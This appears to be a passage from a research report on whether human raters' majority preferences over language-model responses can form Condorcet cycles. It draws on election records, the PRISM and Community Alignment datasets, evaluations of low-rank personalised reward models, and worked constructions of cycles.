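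Most of the failures contain a pattern with three voters and eight candidates. One candidate is central, and for every group of one, two or three voters, there is another candidate that exactly the voters in that group prefer to the central one. On a map, the voters who prefer one candidate to another lie on one side of the straight line halfway between the two. The pattern would therefore need lines that divide four points, the three voters and the central candidate, in every possible way. No four points in a plane allow this. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them, and if the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

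However, much of PrefLib consists of sports results and music charts, in which each "voter" might be a race or a week. Such data show how demanding the condition is, but are weaker evidence about people's opinions. Thorburn and colleagues cite an analysis of actual voters by Marc Henry and Ismael Mourifié, which suggests that the Euclidean model does not fit those voters' choices.

Henry and Mourifié studied people who voted in more than one contest at the same US national election. If candidates' positions are known, the spatial model, in which people vote for the nearest candidate, rules out some combinations of votes. Suppose all candidates lie on a left–right line, with the presidential candidates at −1 and 1 and the candidates for Congress at −0.5 and 1.5. Voters left of 0 should choose the left-wing presidential candidate, and voters right of 0.5 should choose the right-wing candidate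 for Congress. No voter is in both groups, so nobody should vote for both of those candidates. Henry and Mourifié tested the model in three elections and strongly rejected it in each. They also examined a version in which candidates can have a quality that appeals to voters apart from their positions. The rejection of the model based on distance alone therefore does not count directly against the model of shared quality plus one line.

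### The record of cycles in elections

Majority cycles are not common, even if real rankings violate all these restrictions. Elkind and colleagues cite five studies that suggest cycles are rare, from Niemi's work on university elections in 1970 to a study of Dutch elections by Ad van Deemen and Noël Vergunst in 1998. Another of the five, Feld and Grofman's *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Cycle?* (1992), analysed 36 elections held by professional associations, unions and non-profit organisations in England and Ireland. Every election had a Condorcet winner, and in nearly all of them, ordering the candidates by Borda score also produced a transitive majority ordering.

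Earlier evidence was limited but included some majority cycles. Van Deemen's 2014 review covered 265 elections from studies published between 1955 and 2010. About 9 per cent had a cycle, but this could be an overestimate if researchers were keener to write about cycles than about their absence. He concluded that the practical importance of the Condorcet paradox was still unsettled. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) describes one of the few examples with a large electorate, a majority cycle in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time.

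Newer collections are much larger. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (2025) examines 253 electoral polls from 59 countries and finds no robust evidence of a cycle in any of them. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted Condorcet winners in nearly 2,000 ranked-ballot elections and more than 22,000 polls from a free online voting service.

| | Number | Average number of options | Without a Condorcet winner |
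|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | 538 | 5 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 5,884 (26.4%) |

*Among polls with a Condorcet winner.

If voters in a large electorate ranked five candidates at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 25 per cent of the time. With seven candidates, this would rise to about 37 per cent. The political elections lack a Condorcet winner far less often.

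The two American exceptions were close contests. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. If 24 of the voters who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson, he would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, with roughly 10,000 voters, the narrowest margin in the cycle was 15 votes, so eight voters could have ended the cycle by reversing their preference between the two candidates in that matchup.

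The online polls are less reassuring. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots on average, compared with tens of thousands in the American and Australian elections. Some of the polls without a winner probably had ties rather than cycles, since ties are common in small groups. But cycles are also more likely in small groups when members lean only slightly in a common direction, because chance can overturn a small lead. A company that asks a few dozen people to rank nine responses has a group about the size of these polls.

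How often a Condorcet winner exists also depends on the source of the rankings. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 sets of rankings, mainly from sport, music charts and statistical indicators. To compare the sources, they drew smaller sets of 15 alternatives and 30 rankings from each. Overall, 86 per cent of these smaller sets had a Condorcet winner, but only 37 per cent did when the alternatives were cities and each ranking used one of twelve indicators of the quality of life. Rankings of football teams or songs in successive weeks mostly repeat each other, whereas a city can do well on one indicator and badly on another. If each rater judged responses by a different criterion, their rankings might look more like the city data than like those from a general election.

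Rare majority cycles are not evidence that voters have single-peaked or value-restricted preferences. Sui and colleagues cite work by Regenwetter and others that finds such cycles hardly ever occur, even though real ballots rarely satisfy the standard restrictions. Net value restriction, or a modest common leaning in a large electorate, could explain both findings.

### From a few candidates to many responses

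The election data mostly cover contests with five to ten candidates, while a language model can produce any number of responses to a prompt. If one triple in 10,000 has a majority cycle, at most one five-candidate election in 1,000 would have a cycle, since each contains ten triples, and researchers could easily conclude that cycles do not occur. At the same rate, a set of 100 responses, which contains 161,700 triples, would have about 16 cyclic triples on average.

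Much of the evidence also concerns only winners. Todd and Volić, for instance, do not count an election as a failure if one candidate beats everyone else and the candidates below them form a cycle. That makes sense for choosing a mayor, but a reward model has to score all the responses.

If raters ranked responses at random, then with enough responses there would almost surely be a majority cycle through all of them. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) cites a 1981 paper by C. E. Bell that proves this. Real rankings are not random, which makes cycles much less common, as the low rates in elections show. But adding responses can cause cycles even among raters who closely fit the one-line model, because it creates closer comparisons.

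Suppose raters disagree mainly along one dimension, and a second dimension never changes any rater's comparison of two responses by more than two points. The median rater on the first dimension, ignoring the second, gives five responses the scores 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Every gap is larger than two points, so the majority agrees with the median rater on every pair and cannot cycle. Now suppose the same raters compare 101 responses, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100. Neighbouring responses are only one point apart, so the second dimension can reverse the majority's preference between them. The majority's preferences among the original five would still contain no cycle.

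In this example, the median rater must give similar scores to all three responses in a cycle of three. At most two of the three majorities can go against the median rater's scores, each by no more than two points. The three scores therefore lie within four points of each other on a scale of 100, and the median rater loses little whichever response the developers choose. A longer cycle can cover more of the scale, because each step can move the majority's choice down by up to two points.

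## What comparisons of model outputs reveal about raters

Surveys and elections are indirect evidence about raters, who compare texts rather than parties or candidates. Two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, record which person made each judgement of a language model's responses, so researchers can use them to study how raters differ. The most careful analysis so far predicts raters' choices equally well whether or not it allows for differences between them. This result doesn't mean raters agree, and neither dataset can show whether their majority preferences form cycles.

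### Who rated what

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries. They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about something important to the person, and two about something controversial where they live. Participants wrote their own opening prompts. Up to four of 21 models replied, and participants rated each reply on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies to rate at each turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

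Before the conversations, participants rated how much various qualities in a model mattered to them. Most considered factuality, fluency and helpfulness important, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. The average score was 54, and answers were spread widely on both sides of it.

Participants' ratings of the models also varied with where they lived and what they talked about. Kirk and colleagues combined the ratings into an overall ranking of the 21 models and recalculated it for different groups. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this variation could arise because people in different places ask about different things. But people still disagreed when their prompts were practically the same,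 as when fourteen participants, seven religious and seven not, asked whether God exists.

In the American sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's favourite only 45 per cent of the time when it appears with three other randomly chosen models. Kirk and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect one model to satisfy everyone. The most popular model could still be a Condorcet winner, because it could beat every rival head to head without being most people's favourite out of four. Their overall ranking can't show whether it is, because the ranking method scores every model whether or not the majorities cycle. Three models in an evenly balanced cycle would get equal scores.

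Community Alignment is a larger dataset than PRISM and has more data on each person. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected its 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, a rater picked a favourite from four responses. The median rater made 67 of these choices, while the median PRISM rater judged 19 sets of responses. At least ten people judged the same responses for 2,582 of the prompts, whereas each PRISM prompt had only one rater.

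The two datasets also differ in how their responses were generated. Language models tend to give similar answers when they generate each one separately. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included one expressing traditional values only 15 per cent of the time, on average across models. When they asked a model to write four responses together, with diverse values, the figure rose to 60 per cent. They used this method for the opening responses in Community Alignment. Raters can reveal a disagreement only if the responses differ on the point in question. PRISM's responses came from models working separately, so the dataset may understate how much people disagree.

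### A survey with two poles and a middle

Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that comes close to a test of single-peakedness. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample in each of the same five countries. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared three responses to each, one at each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them. For 70 per cent of the prompts, the dimension was one of the two axes of Inglehart and Welzel's map of values. Each participant saw 20 prompts and, for each one, picked a favourite from the three prepared responses and an ordinary reply from a Llama model.

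The researchers scored each choice as 1 for one pole, 0.5 for the balanced response and 0 for the other pole, then used each person's average scores to place them on the map. The averages clustered around the balanced position, but in every country a substantial share of people fell clearly into each quarter of the map.

An average near 0.5 can come from a participant who chooses the balanced response every time, or from one who chooses each pole half the time and never the balanced response. The second participant might have a valley on every prompt, meaning they rank the balanced response last. Their choices don't prove this, because someone who picks a pole may still rank the balanced response second.

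The spread of the averages is also hard to interpret. If the prompts divide evenly between the two dimensions, each participant saw about seven prompts on each. With that many prompts, even if people had no stable values and picked among the three prepared responses at random, about a quarter of them would average below 0.3 or above 0.7 on a given dimension. The survey shows that people make different choices, but to learn whether each person consistently leans one way, we need to check whether their past choices help predict their later ones.

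### A few shared directions and personal weights

Low-rank reward models make such predictions. They assume that raters differ only in how much weight they give to a few shared considerations. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these models, which works as follows.

1. An existing reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. LoRe does not change this step.
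2. LoRe learns k directions in the space of embeddings. Each direction gives every response a score. One might reward detail and another warmth, for example, although the directions need not correspond to anything we could name.
3. Each rater i has k weights, none of them negative, which add up to 1. The rater's reward for a response is the weighted average of its k scores:

   rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ R₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ R₂(x, y) + … + wᵢₖ Rₖ(x, y)

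4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns differences in reward into probabilities. Training adjusts the directions and all the raters' weights together, to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.
5. For a new rater, LoRe keeps the directions and learns only the weights, which takes far fewer comparisons than learning a whole reward model.

Majorities can cycle when the reward model has three or more directions. With two, they cannot cycle if raters follow their rewards consistently, because each rater's reward is R₂ + wᵢ(R₁ − R₂), a shared quality R₂ plus a single difference that raters weight differently. Bose and colleagues tried from 2 to 50 directions and kept the number that best predicted held-back comparisons, but they don't state in the text which number that was.

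They compared LoRe with a single reward for all raters, trained on the same embeddings.

| Data | Raters | One shared reward | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,286 | 62.5% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 40 | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| PersonalLLM, most varied setting | 2,000 simulated | 86.4% | 93.8% |

Each percentage is the share of new comparisons in which a method predicted the preferred response. Two earlier methods, PAL and VPL, did worse than LoRe on PRISM. PAL, which reached 64.9 per cent, represents each rater as an ideal point. One version of it scores responses by their distance from that point, much like the Euclidean model in political science. VPL summarises a rater's past comparisons in a list of 512 numbers and did slightly worse than the single shared reward.

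PersonalLLM's raters are simulated. The dataset has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, and ten existing reward models score every response. Bose and colleagues created the raters by mixing those ten scores in different proportions, so the differences between raters are low-dimensional by construction. LoRe's success on this dataset shows only that it can find such a structure where one exists.

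The same goes for a related model in Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. It uses raters' characteristics, such as age and education, to predict their preferences. With 20 characteristics and 4,096 features of a response, a full model needs 81,920 numbers to describe how the characteristics and features interact. If two underlying factors are enough to describe these interactions, the model needs only 8,232. Lee and colleagues prove that using fewer numbers leads to better decisions when the assumption holds. They test the method on simulations and on PersonalLLM, neither of which can show whether the assumption holds for people.

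PRISM is therefore LoRe's main evidence from a large group of human raters. The gain of 8.5 percentage points is surprisingly large given that LoRe had fewer than four training examples per rater on average.

A fault in the code may explain it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preprocessing bug affected LoRe's published figures. The released code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected response reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it. LoRe could then identify the rejected response by its punctuation. When Eldagla and colleagues fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than that of the reward model that supplied the embeddings.

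Eldagla and colleagues base their statement that the bug affected the published results on private correspondence with LoRe's authors. It is also unclear how much of the published gain the bug accounts for, since 71 per cent is well below the 98 per cent they got with the faulty code. Until someone repeats the original experiment on corrected data, the PRISM figure is weak evidence that raters differ in ways a few directions can capture.

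### Taking the personal terms away

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues developed, separates what raters share from how they differ. Each rater's weights are the sum of a shared part, w̄, and a personal part, δᵢ. If e(x, y) is the embedding of a response and the columns of V are the shared directions, the rater's reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δᵢ)

Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative, so one rater can like what another dislikes. A penalty on large personal parts helps prevent the model from memorising individual choices. Once the model is trained, setting every δᵢ to zero leaves one shared reward. If accuracy on new comparisons drops, the personal parts had captured real differences between raters.

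The researchers applied this test to 200 English-language raters from Community Alignment. Each choice among four responses gives three pairs, the favourite against each of the others. The median rater supplied 225 pairs. The researchers tried between 1 and 20 directions and repeated each fit five times.

| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model, without further training | 64% |
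| LoRe, on corrected data | about 61% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | about 67% |

LoRe did worse than no further training because it memorised its training data, on which it was 99.5 per cent accurate. Reward Basis Decomposition beat the existing reward model by three percentage points, but the whole gain came from the shared part. Removing all the personal parts changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, which is indistinguishable from zero.

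Eldagla and colleagues checked several ways in which they might have missed a real effect. They removed the penalty, which might have suppressed the personal parts, but this made no difference. Because most raters might have supplied too few comparisons, they also looked at the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250, and the personal parts didn't help for either group. Finally, they trained the model on 140 raters and adapted it to the other 60. With five pairs from each new rater, the adapted model was 1.2 points less accurate than the shared reward alone, and with 50 pairs it was still no better.

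On PRISM, too, a reward fitted to one rater predicted that rater's choices about as well as a reward fitted to somebody else.

A result like this could mean that the method cannot find personal differences, so the researchers tested it on data with known differences. They simulated 60 raters, each with a few likes and dislikes among ten qualities, who judged the same pool of responses. A single shared reward predicted 52 per cent of new comparisons correctly, barely better than chance, while each rater's own reward predicted 91 per cent correctly.

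In a second test, they divided PRISM's raters into two groups and altered the embeddings so that the groups had opposite preferences. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83 with only 15 pairs per rater. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a disagreement of that size.

However, both planted disagreements were easy to find. The invented raters never contradicted themselves, and the researchers left out pairs that a rater would have found almost equally good. In the PRISM test, the planted signal was half as large as the typical difference between two responses, and it split everyone into two opposing camps. The embeddings come from a model trained to give each response one score for all users, so they may have lost some of the features that real raters disagree about. Neither test could detect such a loss, because the researchers planted both signals in the embeddings themselves.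 Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out weaker preferences or ones that the embeddings represent differently.

### Three readings of the result

The first reading is that raters mostly share one ranking, in which case the majority has that ranking too and cannot cycle. Some of the results fit this. The shared reward predicted the choices of the 60 new raters about as well as those of the raters it was trained on. When the researchers split 941 raters into two halves and fitted a reward to each, the two rewards ordered responses very similarly, and each predicted the other half's choices almost as accurately as those of its own half.

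But the shared reward is wrong about a third of the time, which is compatible with a great deal of disagreement. If raters split two to one on every pair, even a perfect prediction of the majority's choice would match only 67 per cent of raters' choices. Two halves of a population can also have the same average preferences even if people within each half disagree strongly. So the results show that raters share a common tendency, but not how many depart from it on any particular pair.

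The second reading is that each rater supplies too little data. Suppose a rater's values make them disagree with the shared reward on one pair in twenty. A rater with 225 pairs contributes about 135 to training, since the researchers set aside the rest for checking and testing. The shared reward gets roughly 40 of those 135 wrong for many reasons, and only about seven of the 40 would reflect the rater's values. A method that adjusts the rater's weights to fit those 40 pairs will mostly be fitting noise. This would explain why adapting to new raters did more harm with five pairs than with 50. It is a less convincing explanation for why the method didn't find large, consistent differences, since the planted signals suggest it would have found them if they existed.

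On the third reading, raters disagree about different things on different prompts. The model gives each rater the same weights on every prompt, so it can use only differences that carry over from one prompt to another. Two raters might disagree about how an AI should answer a grieving person and also about how it should discuss gun laws, without the first disagreement helping to predict the second. The research on American opinion described earlier makes this plausible, since people's stable views on particular issues mostly did not follow from a general ideology.

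The third reading also reconciles this result with the YouGov survey, in which people chose very differently. The second and third readings can both be true, and together they seem more likely than near-agreement. Collecting several prompts on the same issue from each rater could test the third. If personal weights then predicted choices within an issue but not across issues, raters would have stable disagreements that current datasets can't reveal because they contain too few prompts per issue from each rater.

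### Why good predictions do not rule out cycles

Knowing exactly how many directions best predict raters' choices wouldn't be enough to determine whether their majorities cycle, because the directions describe patterns across prompts, while a cycle involves only one prompt.

For example, suppose three raters each rank three responses to each of 1,000 prompts. On every prompt, they hold the three rankings from the headache example, assigned at random. The majority then cycles on all 1,000 prompts, but a rater's first 999 rankings don't help predict their last one. Personal weights would therefore add nothing to a model's accuracy, just as in Community Alignment.

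If the prompts cover 50 unrelated issues, a model may need 50 directions of disagreement to predict everyone's choices, even though raters disagree along a single line on each prompt and majority preferences never cycle.

Testing single-peakedness or value restriction requires many raters to rank the same three or more responses. In PRISM, only one person ranks the responses to each opening prompt, of which there are up to four. If researchers placed those responses on a line, for instance from refusal to full compliance, they could look for individual raters whose rankings have valleys, but they could not work out a majority.

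Community Alignment has several raters for some prompts, but records only each rater's favourite response. Suppose 11 raters choose among responses A, B, C and D. Four pick A, four pick B and three pick C. Their full rankings could be either of the following.

| Favourite | Raters | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D |
| B | 4 | B, C, A, D | B, A, C, D |
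| C | 3 | C, A, B, D | C, B, A, D |

In the first case, A beats B by 7 to 4, B beats C by 8 to 3, and C beats A by 7 to 4, which is a cycle. In the second, every ranking is single-peaked on the line A, B, C, D, and the majority ranks the responses B, A, C, D. The recorded favourites are the same in both cases. Favourites alone can never rule out single-peaked rankings, because every response comes first in some single-peaked ranking. They reveal something definite about the majority's preferences only when more than half of the raters pick the same response, which is then a Condorcet winner. Even then, the other three responses may form a cycle.

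PersonalLLM has complete scores from ten reward models for the same eight responses, so one could count the majority cycles in them. But developers train such models to predict people's preferences in general, and there's no reason to expect the models to disagree with one another in the way that people do.

### A study that would supply the missing rankings

The YouGov survey asked participants to choose their favourite of three prepared responses to each prompt. One more question, asking which response they liked least, would give each participant's complete ranking of the three. About 5,000 people saw each prompt, so researchers could measure each majority to within about 1.4 percentage points, or about 3 points within a single country if the country samples were equally large.

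Such a survey would test single-peakedness directly, since any participant who likes the balanced response least violates it on the line the researchers had in mind. It would also show whether there are enough of those participants, and whether the rest are evenly enough divided, to create a majority cycle like the one in the filing-cabinet example.

Raters in Community Alignment could rank all four responses if they were also asked which of the remaining three they prefer, and then which of the last two. But most of its shared prompts would need more raters. If a population is evenly split between two responses, a sample of ten people will divide 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time. With three such comparisons per triple, many of the cycles in a sample of ten would be due to which raters happened to take part.

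A good study would also ask the same people to rank some of the responses again a few weeks later. This would help distinguish cycles caused by real disagreement from cycles caused by inconsistent answers. The researchers should choose any line they want to test before they see the rankings, because choosing it afterwards will exaggerate how well it fits.

With thousands of participants, almost every triple will probably violate strict value restriction. Researchers would learn more by reporting how many raters they would have to exclude for it to hold, and whether it holds after opposite rankings cancel out. They could also count the majority cycles and record how narrow the majorities are. A cycle whose narrowest majority is 51 per cent might vanish in the next sample, whereas one with three majorities of 60 per cent would be strong evidence that no single score can represent what those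 raters want.

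## The argument from open-ended text

Nobody has yet collected the rankings that would show whether raters' majorities cycle over a model's responses, but we can ask what the nature of text should lead us to expect. An election has a few candidates. A language model can write responses with almost any combination of features, and some combinations might produce a cycle. The argument has three premises:

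1. A guarantee against cycles must cover every three responses the model could give.
2. The length, tone, caution, slant and content of a text can vary largely independently of one another.
3. Raters disagree about at least two of these attributes, beyond what they all regard as quality.

If all three are true, some set of three responses will violate value restriction, and developers have no guarantee of a transitive majority. Majorities could therefore cycle, but the argument doesn't establish how often they do, or whether they cycle over differences that anyone cares about.

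### The responses a guarantee has to cover

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare an ordinary vote with the training of a reward model.

| | Voting | Learning from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | Fixed and finite | Samples from a structured but infinite space |
| Who judges what | Each voter often ranks every candidate | Each rater sees few responses, and few raters see each response |
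| Result | One winner or a few | A function that scores any response, even an unseen one |
| Test of success | How well the result treats these voters and candidates | How well the function works for all possible prompts and responses |

In an election, this would mean rating candidates who have not yet stood. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model must also generalise from the developers' prompts to other prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population. A restriction must therefore hold beyond the responses that raters saw.

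However, an infinite space of responses does not by itself create majority cycles. Dai and Fleisig describe each response by a list of features and each rater by a list of weights, and the rater's reward is the dot product of the two. As before, if the raters' lists of weights all lie on one straight line, majority preferences cannot cycle, however many responses there are.

Dai and Fleisig treat each prompt–response pair as one alternative, because the reward model has to score every such pair. But a guarantee against cycles only needs to cover every three responses to the same prompt. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities for these comparisons unchanged.

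It can also ignore the many strings of text that a model would almost never produce, but training can make rare responses common. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr), where r is the response's reward and β controls how strongly training favours high-reward responses, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives some response once in a thousand attempts, and that response scores seven points higher than every other. With β = 1, it makes up more than half of the model's output after training. Developers therefore need to worry about responses the model might give later, which they may never have shown to a rater.

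### How independently text can vary

Some attributes of a text limit one another. A refusal cannot contain step-by-step instructions, and a 20-word answer cannot list every possible cause of a headache. Other attributes, such as length and tone, seem to limit one another less, since a writer can make a long answer either warm or curt.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can change some attributes of a text without disturbing others in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models to rewrite news articles, social media posts, and extracts from novels and film synopses, and measured reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, each of which they describe as "independently manipulable in theory". Their main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each.

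The models did poorly. Even with Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure, the unrequested part of a change was typically about 72 per cent as large as the whole change. More careful prompting didn't solve the problem. Choosing the best of many attempts reduced the error, as did further training in a simpler test with two attributes, but side effects remained.

These results are compatible with the premise that text varies freely, because a cycle doesn't require a model to hit a target on request. When raters disagree about two attributes, a cycle requires three responses that don't lie on a straight line when plotted by those attributes. Unrequested changes help move responses off a line, unless the attributes always change together in fixed proportions. The success of repeated sampling suggests that they don't, since some attempts came much closer than others to the requested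 combination. However, the study covered only style. Caution, slant and content might be harder to separate, and newer models may control all of them better.

Existing responses to the same prompt also have different strengths. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The researchers built four sets of between 216 and 363 cases in which the ratings appear to form a cycle. In their example, response A is more honest than B, B is more helpful than C, and C is more honest than A. This is not a majority cycle, because the honesty ratings alone give the consistent order C, A, B, and raters who differ only in how they weight honesty against helpfulness cannot produce a cycle. The cases are evidence that responses differ on more than one scale, but not that majority preferences over them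 are cyclic.

### A cycle from three raters

If responses can vary freely and three raters disagree in two ways, we can construct a majority cycle. Each response has a quality and a position on two attributes, such as length and caution. Every rater gives quality a weight of 1, and rater i gives the attributes weights sᵢ and tᵢ, so the rater's reward vector is (1, sᵢ, tᵢ).

The construction needs the three raters' vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the other two. Here, this holds exactly when the points (sᵢ, tᵢ) form a triangle rather than a straight line. This is the sense in which the raters must disagree about two attributes.

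When the vectors are linearly independent, we can change quality and the two attributes so that the three raters' rewards change by any three numbers we choose. The required changes solve three linear equations in three unknowns, and independence guarantees a solution. We choose the following differences in reward.

| Difference | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | 1 | −2 |
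| B minus C | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| C minus A | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The construction can start from any response B. Applying the change in the first row to B gives A, and applying the opposite of the change in the second row to B gives C. Because each column adds up to zero, the third row is then the change from A to C. Raters 1 and 2 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 3 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The two-line example earlier in the report is a case of this construction with three responses of equal quality.

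The responses don't need to match these numbers exactly. Every gap in the table is at least one point, so the cycle remains as long as the error in each comparison is less than one point.

A slight disagreement about the second attribute is enough, but it makes the construction more demanding. Suppose the raters are at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), so they disagree strongly about length and barely about caution. Solving the equations gives the following differences between the responses.

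| Difference | Quality | Length | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | 0 | −30 |
| B minus C | −0.5 | −1.5 | 15 |
| C minus A | −0.5 | 1.5 | 15 |

The responses have to differ at least ten times as much in caution as in length, and a model may not be able to write three sensible responses that do. Shrinking all the differences makes the responses easier to write, but then no rater cares much which one the model gives.

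Arrow's theorem can also apply when raters disagree along two attributes. Suppose raters' positions can be anywhere in the plane of the two attributes, and three responses A, B and C form a triangle in that plane. By choosing a rater's position, we can set the reward gap between A and B and the gap between B and C separately, so all six rankings can occur and the three responses are a free triple. If no three responses lie on a straight line, every triple is free, so Arrow's theorem applies to the whole set. If raters' positions are limited, all raters order two responses the same way when the gap in quality is large enough, so only responses of similar quality form free triples.

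### What changes with many raters

Three such raters in a much larger group are enough to violate value restriction, whatever everyone else prefers, but not to guarantee a majority cycle.

Suppose the raters are spread symmetrically around a centre, so that each rater has a counterpart at the same distance in the opposite direction. The pairing argument used earlier for noisy answers on a single line works here too. If someone at the centre would prefer x to y, at least one rater in each pair does, so y cannot beat x. If that person would be indifferent, x and y tie. Majority preference therefore never cycles, however many attributes there are, even if all six rankings of every three responses appear among the raters.

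Two-dimensional disagreement therefore produces a cycle in a large group only if it is also asymmetric. Real groups are unlikely to be perfectly symmetric, but cycles are easier to end in a group that is nearly symmetric.

Suppose responses A, B and C from the two-line example have equal quality, and the positions of 90 per cent of raters follow independent bell curves on the two lines, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 10 per cent are split equally among the positions of the three original raters. Each majority in the cycle is then about 51.7 per cent, as it was when the 90 per cent ranked at random. With only the three original raters, A's quality has to rise by more than one point to end the cycle. In the mixed group, a rise of slightly more than a tenth of a point is enough, because many raters are nearly indifferent between A and C, and a small improvement leads them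 to prefer A.

Shared quality therefore protects large groups from majority cycles better than the three-rater example suggests. How much it protects them in practice depends on the shape of raters' disagreement, which current datasets do not measure well enough.

### Random rankings and what they assume

Some theorems seem to make cycles almost inevitable. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three raters rank n responses at random, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is at least

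1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially.

Three raters produce a cycle on a given triple of responses with probability 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent. If we divide 100 responses into 33 separate triples, with one response left over, cycles occur independently across the triples. The probability that none of the 33 has a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15 per cent. With 300 responses, and so 100 separate triples, it is about 0.3 per cent. The full set contains many other triples, which can only make a cycle more likely.

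Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which better responses have larger weights. A rater draws a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then draws a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If three responses have weights of 9, 3 and 1, the probability of a cycle among three raters is 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent when the weights are equal. But the theorem assumes that all weights stay between two fixed limits, however many responses there are. As the number of responses grows, many must have nearly equal weights, and triples of these have close to a 5.6 per cent chance of a cycle.

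Thorburn and colleagues derive an upper limit on how many random profiles fit a d-Euclidean model, in which raters and responses are points in d-dimensional space and raters prefer nearer responses. The limit comes from the probability of finding a circular profile that the model cannot represent. For 100 raters and 20 responses, their formula implies that fewer than one random profile in a million fits a two-dimensional model.

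A map of ten responses can hold fewer than 0.03 per cent of their 3.6 million possible rankings. The responses form 45 pairs, and the line halfway between the two responses in each pair separates the raters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. These 45 lines divide the plane into at most 1,036 regions, and all the raters within a region have the same ranking. Thorburn and colleagues also calculate that, in some cases, a map gets at least 7 per cent of the pairs wrong when it approximates a new random ranking.

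Both sets of results assume that rankings are random and that any ranking can occur. This assumption excludes a domain restriction, so the results cannot be evidence that there isn't one. If raters instead drew their rankings at random from the single-peaked rankings on one fixed line, the probability of a majority cycle would be zero for any number of responses.

The Luce model has this problem too. It gives every ranking a positive probability, though some rankings are more likely than others. Its raters all share the same weights and differ only by chance, so how one of them orders three responses gives no information about how that rater orders three others. But a person who likes brief answers would favor them throughout the set, and domain restrictions describe this kind of regularity.

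Liu and colleagues acknowledge that uniformly random rankings are a strong and often unrealistic assumption, and that in practice raters usually rank only a few responses. Thorburn and colleagues say it is unclear how their bounds would change if some rankings were more likely than others. Even if real rankings did not fit a low-dimensional map, their majorities might still be transitive, as the election data suggest.

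### Cycles among near-copies

Majority cycles can arise even if responses can vary freely only on a small scale. If we divide every reward gap in the three-rater construction by ten, the same majorities still form a cycle, but among responses that barely differ. The argument therefore needs text to be freely adjustable only around a single response, which is easier to accept than complete independence across all possible texts. However, cycles among such similar responses matter less.

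If the three raters answer with the noise that the Bradley–Terry formula describes, their majorities become very narrow as the responses become more alike.

| Reward gaps | Average share of answers for each winner |
|---|---|
| One tenth of those in the construction | 50.004% |
| As in the construction | 52.7% |
| Three times as large | 63.6% |
| No noise | 66.7% |

When the gaps are small, halving them cuts each winner's lead over 50 per cent to about an eighth of its size. Researchers would need more than 500 million answers on each pair to reliably detect the cycle in the first row. The choice among the cycle's three responses changes no rater's reward by more than 0.2 points.

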